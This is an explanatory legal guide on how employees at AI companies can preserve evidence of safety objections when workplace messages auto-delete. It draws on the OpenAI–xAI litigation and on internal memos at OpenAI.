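# How AI lab employees can preserve evidence of safety concerns when internal records are ephemeral

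## What evidence an employee can keep, and what stands in the way

People who build and test AI models are often the only ones in a position to notice that a safety measure has failed or that nobody carried it out. They usually raise objections over workplace chat, and many chat systems can delete messages on a schedule. An employee who later reports the problem to a regulator, or sues after a dismissal, may find that no record of it remains. In the United States, employment, contract and trade-secret law and the rules of court procedure all affect what that employee may write down, keep, copy or hand over.

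Suppose a researcher learns that her team is about to release a model without running a planned test for dangerous cyber capabilities. She objects in a chat thread, and her manager replies that there is no time for the test. Thirty days later, the thread is automatically deleted. Six months later, the company fires her, citing poor performance. She wants to prove that the team skipped the test, but she also needs to prove that she objected at the time, because her message may have been the act that the law protects.

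A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content and recipient. Retaliation is any punishment for making one, from dismissal to a withheld promotion or a cut in duties. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that the employee should have to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. They also recommend that the law presume retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, modeled on California's SB 497. Both proposals depend on her being able to prove that she made the report and when, but without the message thread containing the report, she has only her word against the company's.

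### Who decides how long a message lasts

Ephemeral messages delete themselves after a fixed time, in apps such as Signal or XChat (the messenger of the social network X) or in a company's own chat system. In a company system, the employer decides how long messages last. Slack, for example, lets workspace owners set the period. According to Slack's help pages, paid plans keep messages for the lifetime of the workspace by default, so if a thread there disappears after thirty days, someone chose that setting. Deletion runs once a day, is permanent, and includes messages that an employee has pinned or saved. Shortening the period can delete old threads soon after the change.

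Owners can also let members set their own retention period for private channels and direct messages, so the researcher's manager might have set it. When someone changes the setting for a single conversation, Slack posts a notice there, according to its *Edit message retention settings for specific conversations*. The thread may still exist where she can't see it, because a company with approval to export all its conversations can delete messages from a channel and keep them in the exports. To her, this looks the same as permanent deletion, so a note that the conversation took place, with its date and channel, is useful either way.

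In Signal, an encrypted messenger, anyone in a chat can set a timer of up to four weeks that makes messages disappear, unless a group's administrators have restricted that power. The countdown starts for the sender when the message is sent and for the recipient when they read it. When it ends, the app deletes the message from disk. Signal cautions that the feature offers no defence against an adversary, since a recipient can photograph the screen.

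Companies can have legitimate reasons for using disappearing messages. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021), written by a working group on electronic evidence, says that data-protection rules pushing firms to hold less data can conflict with legal duties to keep it. A company's motives can also be disputed. OpenAI (2026), for example, alleged in a court filing that its competitor xAI used Signal and XChat messages that were deleted within a week in order to destroy evidence.

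The main legal limit on deletion is the duty to preserve, which requires a party to stop deleting relevant records once a lawsuit or investigation can reasonably be expected. Losing or destroying evidence in breach of this duty is called spoliation. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce US antitrust law, updated their standard document demands to address collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging. The department warned that failure to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges.

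A company's duty to preserve evidence gives the researcher only limited help. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that the federal court rule on lost electronic evidence does not cover information lost before that duty began. If nobody could reasonably foresee a lawsuit in the month after her objection, the automatic deletion of the thread was probably not spoliation. Even if the company did break the duty, a court would have to find that it intended to deprive her of the messages before imposing the heaviest sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the company. Lesser measures require a showing that the loss harmed her case, which is hard to judge when nobody can read the messages. A dated note of what they contained would help the judge assess that harm.

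The duty to preserve evidence also applies to the employee. If she is thinking of suing, she can foresee the lawsuit before the company does, and from then on the disappearing messages on her own phone may be relevant records. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence*, a guide for people considering whether to speak out, includes advice from Mary Inman, a lawyer at Constantine Cannon, to delete nothing, even documents that make the employee look bad.

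### Four kinds of evidence

The least risky record the researcher can keep is a contemporaneous memo, which is her own account of an event she witnessed, written at the time or soon after. It is useful because it is dated and specific, recording which test and model were involved, who objected, and who answered and in what words. Its weakness is that its author has a stake in the dispute, and the rules of evidence reflect some caution about this. *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, a federal rule of evidence, allows a witness's record to be read to the court if she no longer remembers the event well enough to testify fully, made the record while the matter was fresh, and recorded accurately what she knew. The record becomes an exhibit only if the opposing side offers it. The memo stays low-risk as long as it describes events. If it copies out evaluation scores or a training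 method, it contains the same confidential information as the original file, and keeping it at home raises many of the same problems.

A written report filed inside the company can prove that the company knew of a concern and when, which a private note cannot. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that almost all whistleblowers who came forward had already tried an official channel without success. But the report sits in the company's systems, under the company's retention settings. At OpenAI, according to Transformer, the channels run through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that answers to the board, with monthly updates to the person who reported. Those updates would create a series of dated replies, though the employee would still need a lawful way to keep them.

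Internal reports pose a further problem for safety staff, because raising concerns is their job. When a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) flags a danger, her employer can argue that she was only doing that job. Ganz and Koch note that states do not consistently protect this "duty speech". A message that is clearly a complaint and names the decision she objects to is probably harder to pass off as routine work than a comment in a test thread.

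A copy of a company document, such as a test log, is usually the strongest proof of what happened, because it does not depend on anyone's memory and the company will struggle to disown it. It is also the most dangerous evidence to hold. Lawyers use the term "self-help discovery" for an employee taking company documents on their own initiative to support a claim or report. *Self-Help Discovery Carries Serious Risks in Employment Disputes* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), by two employment lawyers, warns that employers dismiss people for this and bring counterclaims for breach of confidentiality, which can shift the dispute from the company's conduct to the employee's. The article suggests leaving the documents in a clearly labelled folder on the work system and keeping a personal log of each one's date, subject and author. The employee's lawyer can later demand the documents in discovery, the stage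 of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material.

This is sensible advice for email at a company that keeps its email, but it is much weaker when messages are deleted on a timer. The employer still controls the folder, and saving a Slack message does not prevent its deletion. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer whose book the Tech Worker Handbook quotes, observes that courts that punished employees for copying confidential files have said they might have decided otherwise if the employee had shown that the material would have been destroyed. A thirty-day deletion setting looks like good support for that argument, but an employee who relies on it to copy a thread is risking her job on a judge later agreeing.

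Material given to a lawyer or regulator can be any of the above. The company's retention settings can't delete a copy held outside the company, and a government investigator can issue subpoenas, binding orders to produce documents, for the originals. Kohn therefore advises employees to compile, while they still work at the company, a detailed list of what an investigator should ask for. The employee's own lawyer is the easier recipient. According to the law firm Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog*, someone considering a whistleblower case may generally discuss confidential company information with her attorney, but not classified information or the company's own legally privileged material. Inman adds that notes a client takes at her lawyer's direction are arguably protected, but notes taken in the ordinary course of the job probably are not.

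### Four obstacles

Contracts are the first obstacle employees meet, often on the day they join. A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from disclosing the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause bars her from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. It doesn't stop her from keeping a memo, but it can stop her from using it in public. OpenAI's exit paperwork included broad terms of both kinds before OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff asked for a right to warn in a 2024 letter. Bullock and Arnold (2025) say in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a company might well lose if it tried to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower. They add that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet anyway. For an employee weighing legal fees against a clause that may be void, that threat matters more than the likely outcome in court.

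Trade-secret law applies whether or not the employee signed anything. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods easily qualify, and unpublished safety results may too, so the company may have a right to protect a file that shows a danger. Federal law gives whistleblowers limited immunity, but Bloomberg Law considers it unclear whether the immunity covers claims of discrimination and retaliation.

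Computer-access laws govern how an employee obtains a file, regardless of what it contains. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and states have their own versions. A blog post written for employers, *An Employee Is Stealing Company Documents...That Can't Be Protected Activity, Right?* (2013), lists these laws among a company's possible responses, along with a court order for the return of the data and, in grave cases, a report to the police. It also advises companies to check for whistleblower protections before acting. Inman draws the practical line between documents that belong to a person's job and "fishing expeditions". She recalls a client who faced criminal charges for stealing his boss's password to get damaging information.

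The company's legal privilege is the obstacle that outsiders are least likely to expect. It keeps confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice out of an opponent's hands. An employee may properly receive such messages at work, but Inman warns that if she passes them to her own lawyer or to a government team, she may taint the recipients and force them to withdraw from the case. Inman advises telling the lawyer which documents might be privileged without handing them over, so that a separate attorney can screen them. If a company sends safety complaints to its legal department, it could well claim privilege over some of the replies.

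### Disclosing and taking

Whistleblower statutes mainly govern whether an employer may punish someone for telling a particular recipient a particular thing. The usual remedy, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is compensation or the return of the lost job. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* points out that California's general statute protects reports of illegal acts, while New York's also protects reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety. Skipping a safety test may break no law, so a researcher who reports it could be protected in New York but not under California's general statute. California has since narrowed that gap with SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models, but its AI-specific protection covers only employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of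 critical safety incidents.

Permission to take documents is separate from permission to report, and most of the litigation concerns the taking. If the researcher tells a regulator from memory, with her memo beside her, that the team skipped the test, she has disclosed information without taking documents. If she sends the downloaded test log, she has done both, and a company that may not punish her for the report may still pursue her over the download. *Taking Company Documents to Support Whistleblowing*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, describes a conflict between two national policies, one against the theft of trade secrets and one in favour of whistleblowers. One federal court in California treated the questions separately, according to a summary on JD Supra, which carries law firms' articles. The court refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement against an employee's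 reports to federal agencies, held that leaks to the press were not protected, and called for a "nuanced" approach to the files he had copied.

Whether the law protects an employee who takes documents depends on the state, the facts, the recipient and sometimes the statute. Orrick's *Court-Sanctioned Employee Theft?* (2016) cites an administrative judge's finding that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law against corporate fraud, protected an employee who removed sensitive company data and later gave it to the tax authorities. New Jersey's highest court has protected some document-taking in civil discrimination cases. But after a school-board employee there took hundreds of confidential files and her lawyer produced them in her civil suit, a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. Crowell & Moring's *'Watch List' Update* reports that the court rejected her argument that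 the protection in civil cases shielded her from prosecution.

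## Deleted messages at xAI and a former executive's sworn account

The lawsuit in which OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence is a business dispute unrelated to safety. But it has produced a former executive's sworn account of how the leaders of an AI company used ephemeral messages, and the legal rules at issue would also apply to the researcher whose chat thread disappeared.

In June 2024, Apple and OpenAI announced that Apple would integrate ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. X Corp., the company behind the social network X, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued both of them in August 2025 in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They claim the arrangement unfairly excludes rival chatbots, including xAI's Grok, and are seeking billions of dollars in damages. Apple and OpenAI denied the claim, and a judge let the case go ahead in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI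 accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*.

### The finance chief's declaration

That November, OpenAI asked X and xAI to admit that their executives and employees had used ephemeral messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. A party that receives such a request must admit the point, deny it, or explain in detail why it can do neither. According to OpenAI, the two companies first objected that the question was irrelevant, then denied it on 31 December, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI's lawyers called this evasive because the messages would already have deleted themselves. In February 2026 they asked the court to treat the point as admitted and to find that X and xAI had committed spoliation.

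Their main evidence was a declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April until 25 July 2025. He describes disappearing messages as "the default way to communicate within the company". As soon as he joined, John Hering, an xAI investor and a close friend of Musk, told him to use them. He and Musk discussed business only over Signal and XChat, and Musk set those messages to delete within a week. The messages covered xAI's strategy and finances, and how Grok compared with competitors' chatbots. Executives used shorter timers for more sensitive information. In his 25-year career, he had never worked at a company that used email so little. Musk and xAI were suing OpenAI in a separate case throughout his time there, but he does not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents for it.

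All of this comes from a filing by OpenAI, xAI's opponent in the case. OpenAI's lawyers chose which parts of the declaration to quote, and the witness had joined OpenAI by the time he signed it.

X and xAI have said little publicly about the deletion claim. In a later dispute over Musk's emails, X told the court that Musk "is not a plaintiff in this action" and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). That responds to a complaint about withholding messages, not destroying them. X has also accused OpenAI of having "persistently evaded" X's document requests, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

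As of late November 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas does not appear to have ruled on the February motion. In April, OpenAI filed a related motion for communications in Musk's email and instant-messaging accounts. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray's *Order* (2026), issued in May, required X and xAI to produce relevant documents from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts. Their lawyers said at the hearing that they were still working on the XChats and text messages, and the judge gave them until 3 June to finish. This suggests that some XChats survived, but it is unclear whether any date from the finance chief's months at the company.

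Judge Mark Pittman, who presides over the case, upheld the order in June. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes his reasoning that when a chief executive does company business on an outside account, even a personal one, the company has the right to obtain those documents. An employee could make the same argument about a manager who gives instructions from a private phone.

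Apple has since left the case. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Apple reached a confidential settlement in September, that OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial, and that the jury trial is now due to start on 15 March 2027.

### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve evidence depends on whether a party should have foreseen litigation, so a company can't delay it by avoiding talk of a lawsuit. The side that sues normally has the duty first, because it knows its own plans.

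The xAI dispute depends heavily on when the duty to preserve evidence began. OpenAI puts it at 10 June 2024, the day of the Apple announcement, when Musk threatened to ban Apple devices at his companies. That threat is weak evidence that he was planning an antitrust suit. He publicly promised "immediate legal action" only in August 2025, more than two weeks after the finance chief had left. X and xAI must have been preparing before then, since a complaint of this kind takes time to write, but OpenAI gives no date for that. If the duty began in August, everything the finance chief saw happened too early to count as spoliation in this case.

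OpenAI also argues that the earlier lawsuit already required Musk's companies to preserve records. This solves the timing problem, but a duty to keep records for one case does not automatically extend to the next. OpenAI would need to show that the same messages mattered to both.

Once the duty begins, a company must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records. Its lawyers usually send a notice, called a litigation hold, to the people likely to have them, and its IT staff turn off automatic deletion for those people. That is why OpenAI emphasized that the finance chief doesn't recall such a notice.

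Before the duty to preserve evidence begins, routine deletion is generally lawful, even when the company wants to keep the messages from outsiders. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), a case about the shredding of Enron documents, the Supreme Court observed that many businesses have retention policies designed partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager ordinarily does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid policy. Some laws do require companies to keep particular records. For example, federal rules make employers keep a dismissed employee's personnel records for a year, but a chat thread about a model test probably isn't a personnel record.

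An auto-delete timer that was lawful when the company set it becomes a problem if it keeps running after the duty to preserve evidence begins. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed in this duty by letting employees decide whether to save chats that otherwise expired after 24 hours.

### What a court can do about lost messages

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic messages in federal civil cases. Before it can order a remedy, the court must find that a party should have preserved the messages, that they were lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps, and that further discovery can't restore or replace them. If a manager's Signal messages are gone from his phone but a colleague has screenshots of the whole exchange, the court has no loss to remedy under this rule.

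If the messages really are gone and the loss has harmed the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might allow extra questioning of witnesses at the company's expense, and might also let both sides tell the jury about the deletion and argue over what the messages probably contained. This could help a dismissed researcher a good deal, because she could testify that she objected in the thread and that the company let it expire after she had complained of retaliation. The jury could weigh that with the other evidence.

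A court can impose the heaviest sanctions if it finds intent to deprive the other side of the messages, even if it does not find harm. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable, or end the case in the other side's favour.

The presumption requires intent because people who destroy a message to keep it out of court probably believe it would hurt them. A message lost through carelessness may have helped the person who lost it, so the loss is weak evidence of what it contained. Some federal courts used to allow the presumption for mere negligence, but the drafters of the current rule, adopted in 2015, rejected that approach.

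People rarely say they intend to hide evidence, so judges often infer intent from timing. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a trade-secret case about self-driving cars, the chief executive of a company on the losing side introduced an ephemeral messaging app and told employees they had "better" use it. The court imposed sanctions that ended the case. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the defendants moved to Signal and turned on automatic deletion soon after learning that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating them.

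The finance chief, by contrast, says xAI's leaders were already using short timers when he arrived, months before Musk publicly threatened this lawsuit. A standing habit is harder to connect with one particular case. OpenAI relies on his statement that Musk preferred these settings "to ensure that communications were not preserved". But someone can want messages to vanish because he fears leaks or hackers, and what matters under Rule 37(e) is whether he wanted to keep them out of litigation. The shorter timers for sensitive subjects fit either motive.

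That may be why OpenAI did not ask for the heaviest sanctions straight away. It asked the court to make the plaintiffs and their executives stop using ephemeral messages for business and certify that they had stopped. It also asked the court to appoint a neutral forensic inspector, and proposed that the court decide on further penalties after seeing the inspector's results.

### How an employee can start the duty

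An employee can sometimes make it unlawful for her company to keep deleting messages automatically. The best-known example is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), in which Laura Zubulake, an equities saleswoman, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination. The judge held that the bank's duty to preserve evidence began about four months before she filed a federal discrimination charge, because by then almost everyone involved with her had recognised that she might sue. The judge added that speculation by one or two colleagues would not generally be enough.

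What an employee writes therefore matters. If a researcher reports only that the team skipped a test, the company can plausibly say it took this for an ordinary technical disagreement. If she instead writes to human resources that she objected to the release on a certain date, that her manager has since taken her off the project, and that she considers this retaliation, the company would find it much harder to say it did not foresee a lawsuit. It is uncertain how a court would treat a safety complaint that mentions neither punishment nor a broken law.

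In a preservation letter, a lawyer tells the company that the employee may bring a claim and asks it to keep the relevant records. A good letter names the people, channels and dates involved. It asks the company to turn off automatic deletion, including on personal phones that managers use for work, and to confirm in writing that it has done so. It needs no technical detail, because the company can look up what is in its own channels. The letter isn't a court order, and the company may refuse to keep more than the dispute justifies. But a company that receives the letter and leaves automatic deletion on will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps, and a judge may infer that it deleted the records on purpose.

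Sending a preservation letter quickly matters more than how it is worded. The researcher's thread was deleted after thirty days, so a letter in the first few weeks could have saved it. A letter sent on the day of her dismissal would have come about five months too late for the thread, but it could still have saved her managers' messages about the decision to dismiss her, which may be just as useful for proving retaliation.

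The disadvantage of sending the letter is that the company learns she has a lawyer and is thinking of suing, when she may still hope to settle the matter internally. By then, she will also have a duty to preserve evidence herself.

If the company ignores the letter, a judge can order it to keep the messages. OpenAI cites *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, a 2025 case about US officials' use of Signal, in which a federal judge ordered the officials to preserve their messages and file declarations on the steps they had taken. But such an order requires a lawsuit, and few employees will have sued within thirty days of an argument in a chat thread.

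Individual managers also risk prosecution. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys a record in order to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction faces up to 20 years in prison. The agency need not have opened an investigation, because the law also covers records destroyed "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. Suppose a manager learns that the researcher is about to report the company to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors about its safety tests. He could be committing this crime if he clears the channel to frustrate an inquiry, but not if he knows nothing about the report and the thread expires on schedule.

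The statute has two further limits for someone with a safety concern. It covers federal agencies' matters and bankruptcy cases, so a private lawsuit over a dismissal is not enough to trigger it. A federal agency must also have authority over the subject. A company that skips a voluntary test may have broken no federal rule, but if it told investors it had run the test, the SEC has a reason to look into it.

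### When the employee's messages disappear

OpenAI also supports its claim against Musk's companies by citing *Herzig v. Arkansas Foundation for Medical Care* (2019), in which two former employees suing the foundation deleted their messages. Brian Herzig and Neal Martin had worked in its IT department and claimed that it had dismissed them because of their age. During the lawsuit they reluctantly handed over some of the text messages they had exchanged. They then switched to Signal, set it to delete their messages, and disclosed the change only late in discovery.

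The judge concluded from their technical expertise and earlier reluctance that they had meant to withhold and destroy relevant messages. He called this "intentional, bad-faith spoliation of evidence". He did not have to choose a sanction because he dismissed their claims on the merits.

A worried AI employee could end up in a similar position. She moves to Signal with a colleague who shares her concerns, to keep the company from reading their messages, and turns on disappearing messages as a precaution. As long as no claim is in prospect, that is as lawful for her as it is for the company. Once her own duty to preserve begins, she has to turn the timer off in any chat that touches on the dispute and keep the phone. She should also keep her messages with her lawyer about legal advice, though these normally remain privileged. If she lets her own messages disappear, the company can easily answer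 her complaint about its deletions by pointing to hers.

Employers also look for this kind of conduct when they sue. The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026) reports Apple's allegation that Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer who went to OpenAI, told a colleague to destroy evidence. Apple also accuses OpenAI itself of destroying evidence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case.

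### What a sworn recollection can replace

The messages are gone, but the law allows OpenAI to use the finance chief's memory of them instead. The Federal Rules of Evidence normally require the original of a message to prove what it said. They accept other evidence, including testimony, when all the originals are lost, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed them in bad faith. The researcher could therefore tell a jury what her manager wrote. Someone who had done what Herzig and Martin did might not be allowed to, because of the bad-faith exception.

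The finance chief is most convincing about what he did and saw himself, such as which apps he used with Musk, how long the messages lasted and who told him to use them. He made these statements under oath, and xAI's lawyers can question him about them. Some outside evidence is also consistent with his account. Musk publicly recommended Signal in 2021 and promoted XChat's vanishing messages in June 2025. In 2022, a Delaware judge concluded that people whose messages Musk had to produce in Twitter's lawsuit against him had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

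He is less convincing about motives and about things that did not happen. He infers Musk's purpose from their "interactions", and nobody can check the inference against the messages. He doesn't recall a preservation notice, but xAI may have sent one, since he worked there for less than four months and the other lawsuit was already pending. Judge Pittman relied on the fact that xAI's finance chief had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX email address. 9to5Mac does not identify the finance chief, but if it was the same man, his statement that he communicated with Musk about business "exclusively" over Signal and XChat was too strong.

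OpenAI's brief relies on the former executive's recollection and includes no internal xAI document from him. He thereby avoided one danger, since xAI has sued another former employee, an engineer, over trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) mentions. He named the subjects he and Musk discussed, but the brief quotes no message and gives no figures.

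OpenAI only needs to show what the messages were about, because it argues that relevant messages existed and that xAI let them disappear. The researcher, however, has to prove a particular exchange on a particular day. A memo written that evening would help, and she could use it to refresh her memory before testifying. She should also write down the channel's deletion setting and any change to it. If someone shortened the timer from thirty days to one in the week after her complaint, that change could be her best evidence of intent. The notice recording it may expire with the rest of the thread.

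## Memos written inside OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's accusation against xAI relies mainly on one former executive's memory. At OpenAI, two employees sent written concerns to board members in 2023. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo in a disappearing email, but it later became an exhibit in a federal lawsuit. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job in spring 2024, and he and OpenAI disagree about whether his memo was a reason.

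### Sutskever's memo to the independent directors

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its six-member board. He sent a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive, to the three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November the board removed Altman, who returned within days.

The details emerged in Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, when Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy posted online, Sutskever had told the three directors what he thought of Altman, and either D'Angelo or all three then asked whether he had screenshots to support his view. He could not remember when they asked or how they worded it.

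On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most of what the lawyers went through after that was a series of examples, many with screenshots. One was about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board (DSB), an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever's heading for it was "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira Murati was the chief technology officer, and Jason Kwon was a senior company lawyer.

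Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He sent it in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. The email expired, but the text survived, and Musk's lawyers had it at the deposition. Sutskever had also written a memo criticizing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and he testified that his own lawyers had a copy. Musk's lawyers did not have it, and the two sets of lawyers argued over whether anyone had asked for it.

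A disappearing email deletes the recipient's copy but not copies stored elsewhere. This suited Sutskever, who wanted to limit leaks. But an employee who needs to prove that she made a report wants the record to last. If she sends her only copy in a disappearing email, she may later have to ask the recipients what it said.

### How much of it he knew first-hand

Sutskever assembled most of his written account after the events, and most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. Asked whether the model had gone through the safety board, he said he didn't know. He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

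Other claims had passed through more people. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not ask Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

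The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up. Naming witnesses is probably the best use of second-hand information in a memo, since a director or investigator can then ask them directly.

Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed, had considered it for at least a year, and had waited for a board whose majority was not friendly with Altman, so a lawyer could argue that his memo was one-sided. But when he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain from embarrassing it.

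At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. He also said he had later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he said he had gathered evidence for about a year. At the deposition, he had said that he considered Altman's removal for a year and collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. The two accounts are compatible, but dates on the collected material would have made that easier to check.

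The stronger evidence on the safety board came from Murati, whose recorded testimony the jury heard that month. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. She heard the statement herself, so the jury did not have to rely on what Sutskever had understood from her. Even careful retellings can change details. *Anonymous Sources*, a list of cases kept by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, summarizes a 2025 newspaper report on what seems to be the same episode, but in that summary Altman makes the claim to the board rather than to Murati.

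Nobody has settled the underlying question. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury never reached that point because it found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm's review found the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. That finding concerns the directors' reasons and could be right even if Altman misled Murati.

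### Brockman's diary

The case also exposed a private journal that Brockman has kept on his laptop since 2010. The public learned of it only in January 2026. According to *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, a Wall Street Journal column by Cohen, Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages of it. The judge quoted some passages when she allowed the case to go to trial. Brockman testified that he had written the journal for himself. OpenAI said that Musk's side had taken passages out of context.

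American civil procedure has no general exception for diaries. In discovery, a party can demand any relevant, proportionate material that the other side possesses or controls, unless a privilege protects it. If the researcher sues over her dismissal, the company can therefore ask for her private notes about the test and her manager, and she must hand over the parts that bear on the dispute, including those that hurt her case. A judge can limit who sees the notes and can let her withhold entries about unrelated parts of her life.

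One line that drew attention was Brockman's 2017 question to himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A researcher's equivalent might be an entry about disliking her manager or about a job offer from a competitor. Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class* quotes advice from Sarah Kreps, a technology-policy scholar at Cornell, to record "intent, options, rationale without the snark or speculation". Her advice was for executives, but it suits employees equally well.

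When a diary surfaces in one lawsuit, parties to other lawsuits can ask for it too. Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement learned about Brockman's journal from documents unsealed in Musk's case, where Brockman was a defendant. They requested it from OpenAI, so they had to show that the company controlled the notebook. *Motion for Greg Brockmans Diary* (2026) argued that it did, because Brockman, the company's president, used the notebook to brainstorm about work and OpenAI had already handed over parts of it in Musk's case. OpenAI replied that it might be unable to collect a personal diary.

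On 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge sided with the newspapers and authors and ordered OpenAI to produce portions of the journal, with her reasons to follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A president's notebook is easier to treat as the company's than a junior researcher's, so the order may have little bearing on junior staff. But the same argument could be made about notes that employees make at work about their work, and many confidentiality agreements require departing employees to return notes as well as files.

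### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or main algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, and also sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later. He said that the company's leaders were unhappy about this and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

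OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 and told employees he had leaked information. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document he had written about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said this was normal practice at the time and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because of the security memo.

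An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She disputed his description of OpenAI's security. She also said the company had dealt with the early 2023 breach the newspaper was reporting and had told its board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner described an incident that took place after he wrote his memo, so he and the spokeswoman may have been talking about different events.

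Accounts conflict on why OpenAI fired him, and outsiders have no document that settles the question. Even if he and the company agreed that he sent the brainstorming document out, they could still disagree about whether OpenAI would have fired him for that alone. His best evidence on that point would be what a company representative told him at the dismissal meeting. A note made the same day, with the speaker's name and words, would be stronger evidence than an interview given weeks later.

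It is also unclear whether the memo was a protected disclosure under California's general whistleblower statute, since weak security at an AI company did not obviously break a law in 2023. That is another reason for employees to write down any rule or public promise they think the company is breaking.

### How a memo stands in for a deleted message

Suppose the researcher from the first section wrote this at home on the evening of her argument with her manager:

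> Tuesday 3 March, 8.40 pm. At about 2.15 today I wrote in the release channel that we had not run the cyber test and should not release until we had. About ten minutes later my manager replied, "No time for it, we ship without." I am sure of "ship without" and fairly sure of the rest. Two colleagues, whose names are below, were in the channel, and one replied with a thumbs-up. The channel deletes messages after 30 days. I don't know whether anyone above him approved this. I suspect the launch date was the reason, but he did not say so.

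The thread disappears in April, the company fires her in September, and the trial comes two years later. Her lawyer has to deal with separate objections to her evidence.

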